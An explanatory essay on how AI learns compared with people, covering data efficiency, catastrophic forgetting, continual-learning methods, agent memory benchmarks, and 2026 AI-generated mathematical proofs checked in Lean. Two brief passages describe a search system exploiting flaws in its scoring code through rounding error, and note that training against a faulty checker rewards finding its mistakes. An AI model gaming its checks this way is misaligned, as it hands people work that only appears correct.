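The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to perform as well as these methods did together. That figure is extrapolated to unlimited computation, but the researchers expect the saving to hold for larger amounts of text. Because running many networks takes a lot of computation, they also trained one network, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate the ensemble, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, the same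 approach was 17.5 times as data-efficient as the usual method. In March 2026 the research company Q Labs reported a tenfold saving on 100 million tokens, again with a large ensemble.

Similar methods help machines find rules. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Combining eight such models raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from about 17 to 22 percent.

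A developer can also have a model reword the training text. For its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training on the same passages ten times with training on ten reworded versions once each. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was 23.8 percent with repetition and 28.9 percent with rewording. The rewording added no facts, but it made the facts easier to learn.

Measured savings of five to seventeen times are small compared with a ratio of 115,000. But nobody needs to close that whole gap, since part of it reflects how much more the models learn. A trained model can also be copied, which spreads its training text over all the copies. If a million copies of Llama 3 are in use, that comes to 15 million tokens per copy, about as many words as a child hears in a year and a half.

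### Where the gap costs most

Spreading the cost in this way depends on having the data. People still seem to need far less experience than machines to learn to drive. A writer in Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

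That ratio overstates the difference too. A learner driver has already spent 16 years seeing and moving, Waymo aims to be much safer than a new driver, and many of its miles were driven with paying passengers after the cars had already learned to drive. With driving, a company can also pay for the extra experience its machines need. It can run a large fleet, pool the recordings and simulate dangerous situations, and every car benefits.

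Robots that handle objects are harder to train, because objects and tasks vary so much and there are so few recordings. Training on text may make up for some of the missing data. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The model outperformed most systems that engineers had built specifically to control robots. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model improved even at robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained on, and that it has controlled physical robots as they solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. A general model can apparently reduce the practice a robot needs by a good deal, though a score of 65 percent in simulation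 is well short of what a household would want.

Rare expertise is the hardest kind to teach a machine that needs many examples. A specialist in an old type of turbine may see forty serious failures in a career and learn to recognise the next one from its sound. A company could train a model on those forty cases repeatedly, but even if Muennighoff's curve for repeated data held for turbines, they would be worth no more than about 650 different cases. The company could not run a fleet of failing turbines to collect more, and a simulation would contain only the kinds of failure that its designers already understood. If the specialist never recorded the sounds, no amount of computation could recover them. A more efficient learner could pick up the skill by working beside the specialist for a few years, provided it could keep learning during use.

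## Learning on the job, and the digital substitutes for it

A new employee may be of little use in the first week and indispensable after a year. Language models don't improve this way, because developers normally stop changing the weights before they release a model. Developers could keep training the model while people use it, but further training can destroy what the model has already learned.

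### Why networks forget

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it stopped getting the first set right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network has to judge whether a bird can fly from two facts, whether it has wings and whether it is small. Each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The output is

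*w*<sub>1</sub> × wings + *w*<sub>2</sub> × small,

and a positive output means that the bird flies. Both weights start at zero. The network first trains on sparrows, which have wings and are small, with a target of +1. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally, to 0.5 each.

The network then trains only on ostriches, which have wings but aren't small, with a target of −1. Only the wing weight affects the output for an ostrich, so gradient descent lowers that weight from 0.5 to −1 and leaves the other at 0.5. The network now gets ostriches right, but its output for a sparrow is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it classes sparrows as flightless.

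Weights of −1 and 2 would give the right output for both birds, and gradient descent finds them if training alternates between sparrows and ostriches. If training on sparrows is followed by training on ostriches alone, the training error doesn't include any new mistakes on sparrows.

One remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, as in elastic weight consolidation, a method DeepMind researchers proposed in 2017. In the example, a penalty as strong as the pull of the new task would stop the wing weight at −0.25, halfway between 0.5 and −1. The output would then be +0.25 for sparrows and −0.25 for ostriches, so both answers would be right, though by a smaller margin. But as a network learns more tasks, more of its weights matter to at least one of them, so fewer can change freely to learn new ones.

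### Fast and slow memory in the brain

People can learn about ostriches without forgetting sparrows. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does this with two memory systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, while the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, which can learn from them gradually, mixed with older ones.

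Part of the evidence comes from a patient who had most of his hippocampus surgically removed. In 1957 Brenda Milner and the surgeon, William Scoville, reported that the man could form almost no new lasting memories but kept many older ones. In 2007 Daoyun Ji and Matthew Wilson recorded replay directly, finding that patterns of activity from a rat's waking runs recurred during sleep in both the hippocampus and the visual cortex.

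The division is less neat than the theory suggests. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) cites newer research that finds memories spread across circuits in several brain regions. Its approach is based on a looser principle, that parts of the brain update at many different speeds.

### Weights that keep changing

Behrouz and his co-authors, most of them at Google, compare a language model to a patient who cannot form new memories. A transformer's memory updates at only two speeds. Its attention mechanism takes in each new word immediately but loses everything when the session ends. Its feed-forward layers, which hold much of the knowledge from pretraining, never change after training.

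Their design, Hope, adds speeds in between. It replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that keep learning during use. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. Each block accumulates corrections between updates, then applies them all at once. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it.

The researchers converted Llama 3 models with three billion and eight billion weights to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In three tests where new categories of text arrived one after another, Hope was more accurate than both elastic weight consolidation and similar Llama models that had the examples only in their context (the text a model can draw on at one time).

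A harder test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' pretraining data. The ordinary model could translate from either language when it learned only that one. When it learned one after the other, its translations became almost as bad as if it had learned neither. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's single-language results.

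*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) added an offline phase. The system first activates some unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned, which leaves the old weights unchanged. It then "dreams" by writing its own practice material and training on whatever improves its performance.

In one test, a model trained on 200 passages and then answered questions about them without seeing them again. Ordinary training raised accuracy only from 31.9 to 32.0 percent. The full method reached 46.2 percent, or 36.2 without the dreaming. SEAL, an earlier method from MIT that also trains a model to write its own study material but has no sleep-like transfer between memories, reached 43.2 percent. So most of the gain came from the practice material, and the parts modelled on the brain added a few points. The models were small, and nobody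 has published results for a leading model whose weights keep changing in this way as people use it.

Another method, which borrows little from the brain, limits the damage by changing very few weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), uses a network with a very large table of stored values, only a few of which are used for each input. Training on a new fact changes only the entries most specific to it. After the model had learned a set of new facts, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent after ordinary training. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) applies the idea to existing models by adding such tables to them.

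### Memory in the weights and in the context

Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and store the experience elsewhere, most simply in the context. In his October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel used Llama 3 70B to show how differently a model stores its training data and the text in its context.

The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves

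70 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 16 / (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 0.07 bits

of weight for each training token. For each token in its context, the model stores two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers, at two bytes a number. That makes

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or 320 kilobytes. The model therefore has about 35 million times as much storage for a token in context as for one in training. Karpathy agreed, calling the knowledge in the weights a hazy recollection and comparing the context to a person's working memory.

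The ratio overstates how much more information the model has about text in its context than about text it was trained on. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them. The rest of the 320 kilobytes holds intermediate results, which save the model from reprocessing the earlier text for every new token. Still, the comparison explains why a model can quote a document in its context exactly but often garbles one from its training data.

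It also shows why an agent can't keep everything in context. An agent that reads and writes 500,000 tokens a day would process about 62 million over six months of working days. Keeping them all in Llama's working memory would take 20 terabytes, nearly 150 times the size of the model. Storing them as plain text would take about 250 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

### Notes, files and retraining

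Most agents therefore store their experience as text and bring a little of it back into the context when they need it. They may summarise a long session, write down lessons, or search old files. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep learning this way without changing its weights. Adding a file leaves the existing ones intact, which avoids the risk of overwriting old knowledge through further training.

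For example, *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stored the outcomes of its tasks and any later corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed set of documents. The agent also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

Notes can still interfere with one another once the agent reads them. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave a programming agent a series of code repairs and let it save useful instructions as notes. A note that helped with one kind of repair sometimes hurt performance on another. Filing the notes by type of task and retrieving only the relevant ones raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Across 27 further pairs of runs, with the tasks in random order, the agent with filed notes scored 0.055 higher than one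 that never took notes and 0.063 higher than one with a single shared notebook, so the shared notebook was slightly worse than no notes.

Periodic retraining is slower but changes the model's weights. A developer can pool the experience of many copies by collecting their logs and training the next version on them. Because the developer still has the earlier training text, it can be mixed with the new material to avoid most of the forgetting. This serves the same purpose as replay in the brain, but with a far better record of the past.

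But a user may have to wait months for the next version, and a company that has taught an agent its own procedures may not want them in a model its competitors can use. Notes avoid both problems, so retraining and notes work better together than alone. *Position* (2026) recommends a similar combination, with working and long-term memories outside the weights and occasional training to update the model.

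### Comparisons on the same tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is the most direct comparison so far. It applied eight methods to the same model, Qwen3-8B, which learned first to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer questions about biology. Each stage had 500 training examples.

One method, GEPA, doesn't change the model's weights but repeatedly rewrites its instructions, keeping the versions that score best. During the finance stage it improved accuracy by almost 40 percent. After the biology stage it had lost nearly all of that gain, because it had revised the same instructions to suit the new subject. So catastrophic forgetting can also occur in text, if a program keeps overwriting it.

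The steadiest method was self-distillation, which changes the model's weights. The model trains on the new task but is penalised for moving too far from the predictions of its previous version. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

No method was best at everything. When facts changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, self-distillation had trouble replacing outdated facts because it keeps the model close to its earlier predictions. Reinforcement learning adapted better but was sensitive to errors in the reward. In a test where the agent's earlier actions changed the later tasks, both written notes and ordinary weight training improved on the original model.

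*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, but only with experience stored as text. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. Halfway through, the owner reorganises the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

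To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25 percent.

The best system kept the full history in context. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it gained an average of 25.4 percent, compared with 18.2 percent when the same model had to keep its own notes. A more elaborate notebook system, run on GPT-5.4, cost the most and gained only 8.6 percent. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and stuck to it despite feedback. The sequences had at most 90 problems, so they favoured full histories more than a year's work would.

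These two experiments are hard to combine because the first used a small model, which may make poor use of written instructions, and the second didn't test any system that changes its weights. They do show that, for both people and programs, storing an experience is easier than deciding what it should change.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested agents on 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. The agents' weights stayed fixed, and the agents kept their experience in notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the jobs. This would be a poor score for an employee, but it doesn't measure only learning, because an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. An agent that finds the first assignment too difficult also loses the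 other four.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel's published forecasts show how much can depend on this problem. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They could tidy a transcript or suggest a clip moderately well, but they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked.

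Patel compared the use of written instructions to a saxophone lesson in which a student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the teacher's notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play this way. He also complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

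He therefore expected slow progress. He thought that if AI development stopped, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever agreed with him that the problem was important.

Others disputed this from the start. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that in-context learning would end up somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Amodei thought that the kind of human learning AI lacks probably didn't matter much.

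Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2025 essay that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He thought machines were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He expected machines to automate AI research before they could match the best people at learning on the job.

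At first Patel rejected the idea that automated researchers would solve the problem. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that a machine without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to give machines that ability. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

By October 2026 he had changed his mind. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that machines would match people in every kind of thinking within a couple of years, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). He also described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months but wouldn't say why. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his November essay, in which he predicted that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

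A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research could soon speed up in the same way, and machines would then help to build their successors. The anonymous employee's forecast adds little because nobody outside the company can examine its basis.

Progress in mathematics is good evidence that machines can do difficult research without learning as people do, but weaker evidence that they can learn a job. A mathematician can state a problem completely in a page or two, and a proof checker can verify the answer. Patel's editors had to learn preferences he had never written down, and no program could check their work. His new forecast therefore allows for the possibility that machines built on digital strengths will themselves discover a better way of learning, and it doesn't depend on notes and long contexts having replaced human learning.

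The researcher Ege Erdil argued against a sudden acceleration of this kind in an April 2025 interview with Patel, and thought that full automation was still decades away. AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, so in his view a sudden increase in researchers would not speed it up in proportion. The advances in mathematics don't resolve this objection, because finding a proof doesn't require large experiments.

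## What mass search and automatic checking have achieved

A machine can do mathematics in a way no person could, by making an enormous number of attempts, testing each one with a checker (a program that automatically verifies answers), and keeping those that pass. Most of AI's famous results of 2026 came from fields where answers can be checked this way.

### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a problem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

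1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 500, this gives 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99.3 percent, so a model that is right on only 1 percent of attempts will almost always find the answer within 500. A person who spent a working day on each attempt would need about two years, while a data centre can run all 500 at once.

Real attempts are never fully independent. If a model fails because it lacks an idea, its copies lack the same idea. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 1 percent, but it solves no more problems with 500 attempts at each than with one.

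Without a checker, the extra attempts are almost useless. About five of the 500 answers will be right, but someone who can't tell which ones still has a one percent chance of picking a right one. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

An unreliable checker isn't much better. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 2 percent of the wrong ones. If there are five right answers and about 500 wrong ones, it will accept all five right answers and about ten wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. Training a model against such a checker makes things worse, because it rewards the model for finding the checker's mistakes.

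Mathematicians have an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

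Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone defines "prime" to include 1, Lean will accept correct proofs about a different set of numbers from the one intended. People still have to compare the statement with the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, applied AlphaZero's training method to proofs in Lean. A language model first translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, producing several versions of each. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) puts the total at about 80 million statements. Some translations were wrong, but the system could still try to prove or disprove them.

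A neural network already trained on human-written proofs then suggested each proof's next step. Lean carried out the step and returned what remained to be proved, and a search program explored the most promising continuations. Whenever the search found a complete proof, training made the network more likely to suggest that proof's steps in future. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generated many variants, trained on them, and tried the original again with its updated weights.

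Together with a program for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six Olympiad problems, including one that only five of 609 contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some proofs took days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total. A year later Gemini Deep Think, a general model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, solved five of that year's six problems. The mathematician Eom Sang-il told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slower because it has to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library, while Deep Think can cite it.

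AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better programs instead of proofs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. A language model suggests changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. According to Dong-A Ilbo, AlphaEvolve builds the next round from the top 10 percent and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, and his co-authors tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on some.

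Tao also wrote on his blog in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at exploiting flaws in the checking code, such as by finding degenerate solutions that scored well only because the code allowed too much rounding error.

AlphaEvolve's developers used it to find a faster way to carry out a matrix multiplication needed to train Gemini, which cut the training time by about 1 percent. The saving is small, but it shows that engineers can use mass search while they are still building a more general system.

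Neither program searches blindly. Richard Friedberg's 1958 program changed code at random, but AlphaEvolve's changes come from a model trained on a great deal of human code, so many more of them are worth testing. As language models have improved, developers have needed less specialized software around them. A later DeepMind system for writing Lean proofs solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A much more basic agent also solved all nine when the system's developers tested it on them, though at a higher cost on the harder ones.

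### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points lie on a plane, and he thought a kind of square grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that the model built better arrangements from number systems in algebra, moving to a richer system at each step. Number theorists had used these tools for decades, but experts considered it far-fetched to apply them to this problem. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added program for searching through proof strategies.

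Much larger results followed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. In September OpenAI's agents proved that it can. On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of further papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This concerns systems of equations of the form

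*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub> = *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> (mod *p*),

where *p* is a large prime number. Even if some solution satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 percent is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, the standard approximate methods are already about as good as any fast method can be.

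Later in October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which says that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers all dimensions. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn around.

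In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a problem the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant and the permanent of an *n* by *n* table of numbers add up the same products, except that the determinant gives some of them minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a power of *n*. The proofs show that the number of steps needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of *n*. Anthropic's lower bound grows like e<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>, where *c* is a constant, and OpenAI's grows like the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

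These results took very different amounts of computation and human help.

| Result | What people did | Scale of the search | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results (August) | Chose the problems and prepared the papers with the model | About $2,000 of computation for all ten | Lean for all ten |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Chose the problem and launched groups of agents at variants of it | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars | Lean, after 17 more hours |
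| Unique Games and the rest of the October 6 release | Mostly gave the model a single prompt for each problem | On average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for each result | Lean for many |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | One mathematician directed Claude for six weeks | 17 million lines of Lean | Several independent checkers |

OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes comes closest to the popular idea of a mass search. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents sent one another almost five million messages. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* puts their output at 130 billion tokens, or about 100 billion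 words. A person typing 30 words a minute without a break would need more than 6,000 years to write that much.

Most of the other results needed far less than this. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, puts the cost of the ten August results at about $200 each. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average of three hours for the October release. Large searches may also become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold a year, which would bring a $4 million search down to about $4,000 in five years.

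A low cost per success can hide many failures. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and published 722 papers in 372 groups. If each group settled one problem, the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time. This is generate-and-check on the scale of a whole subject, which is practical when a laboratory can recognise the successes and ignore the rest. For many earlier results, nobody knows the number of failures. Epoch AI, a research group, complains that it is unclear how many people have tried to solve Erdős's problems with AI, which problems they tried, or how much computation they used.

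### When the checking happens

AlphaProof wrote in Lean from the start, so each step was checked as it was written. The 2026 systems often used Lean only later in the process. The Navier–Stokes agents had a proof after 88 hours, and a different model then translated it into Lean. OpenAI obtained its proof of local smoothing on October 18 and finished the Lean version the next day. A model that searches in ordinary mathematical language can't rely on Lean to catch every mistake, so it has to find many itself. Zvi reports that much of the models' reasoning for the October results went to verification.

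The models have become fairly good at checking as well as generating, but Lean is still more reliable. After the October release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof.

Even a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is right. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a study which found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore trust the theorem, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why it is true may be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

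Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the code is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, volunteers confirmed that the statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof added no assumptions. They needed to read only a tiny part of the code to be sure of the result, though nobody, including Alpöge, had understood the whole proof.

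### How human the proofs are

Supporters of the digital route can point to the thousands of agents, how little is lost when an attempt fails, and the automatic checker. They can also cite Thomas Bloom, an expert on Erdős's problems, who said that to disprove the unit-distance conjecture, a person would have needed to spend serious time on it, bet that Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction to more general number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory. Bloom credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and very broad technical knowledge.

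Sustained effort also helped ChatGPT solve the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT points out in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that a problem may stay unsolved because its reputation for being hard keeps people away. The prompt let the model divide the work among up to 64 agents, but Sutherland says most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort.

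But the agents worked persistently on ideas that people had developed. For Navier–Stokes they used a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out without AI. The two mathematicians combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows that together produced infinite speed. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize, and OpenAI's agents found a way to make it smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on closely related problems with Alpöge, has publicly questioned whether OpenAI also took its direction from that work.

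Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* concludes that the unit-distance proof combined existing ideas without introducing a new technique. To Tao, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to draw on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*. The borrowing may sometimes be more direct. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* objects that a passage in another OpenAI proof closely resembles part of a 2016 paper that OpenAI didn't cite but had surely used in training.

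Mathematicians disagree about whether the machines' work looks human. After the unit-distance result, Mehtaab Sawhney said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model's output "really resembles how I work". In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, compares the paper proving it to something written by a person on psychedelics. She also complains that the paper relies on earlier work without explaining how it avoids known impossibility results.

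Much of the criticism is about the writing. As a graduate student, Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on a quantum computing problem that OpenAI's model solved in August. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he writes that long stretches of routine material bury the key idea and that the Lean proof gives no understanding. Buckmaster called the first language-model proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

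A proof's ideas can seem less strange once experts have worked through them. With help from GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz studied the Unique Games proof for about three weeks with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. She then gave two talks on it. Her abstract, in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), describes the main innovation as a new way of constructing a code, built on the Hadamard code, which is familiar to specialists. Other people have shortened the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, and mathematicians are beginning to understand it.

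Machines' ability to try many objects cannot fully explain what they have proved, because the Unique Games, local smoothing and Riemann proofs are not examples or counterexamples. For a while, the results did seem to fit that explanation. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, observed in August that the most notable results from language models tended to be examples or counterexamples, as Tsai (2026) records in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*. Search suits such results because a single object that works is enough.

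The models learned from mathematicians' writing and reason in the same language, so some resemblance to mathematicians would be unsurprising however the models work internally. Most of the concepts in these proofs seem to have come from human texts, and digital computers supplied the volume of work and the certainty.

### Screens for people and interfaces for programs

Developers of agents face a similar choice between human and digital ways of working. An agent can use a website as a person does, by reading pages, clicking and typing, or it can call an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that programs use to exchange data directly.

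Suppose an agent has to add up a shop's 3,000 orders. The website shows 50 orders per page, so the agent must read 60 pages. If it handles each page correctly 99 percent of the time, it gets the right total only 55 percent of the time. Through an API, it can request all the orders at once and add them up with a short program.

In 2024 Yueqi Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared agents that browse websites as a person would with agents that call APIs, the interfaces websites provide for programs. They used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum, and ran every agent on the same language model, GPT-4o. The agent that could only browse completed 14.8 percent of the tasks, the one that could only call APIs 29.2 percent, and one that could do both 38.9 percent. The combination did best because many websites give programs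 access to only some of what a visitor can do.

Agents have since become much better at using screens. OSWorld tests them on ordinary computer tasks with a mouse and keyboard. People complete about 72 percent of the tasks, and the best model completed 12 percent when the test appeared in April 2024. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 75 percent of a corrected version. Copying how people use a computer is therefore practical now, and it gives agents access to old software that has no API. This is a reason to imitate people only where the software was built for people, since the results don't suggest that clicking through pages is a better way to handle information.

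### Work that is harder to check

According to OpenAI, Terence Tao and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed in March 2026 how AI can help with neglected mathematical problems, especially where results can be reliably verified. Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Even in theoretical physics, researchers need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories, and Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

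METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on longer practical tasks, most of them in software. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also finds that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score.

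A 50 percent success rate is more useful when work can be checked automatically. If a company has good tests for a 27-hour programming job, it can run three independent attempts and have an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will pass. Without tests, it has a 50 percent chance of getting bad work and must pay someone to check it. The time horizon is therefore most informative about jobs that companies can test.

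OpenAI uses agents in its own research, where some tasks have a clear test and others don't. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October these agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Engineers can check that code by running and timing it, so the lack of a check doesn't explain the low success rate. An agent may also need to know how a large system fits together, which employees usually learn on the job.

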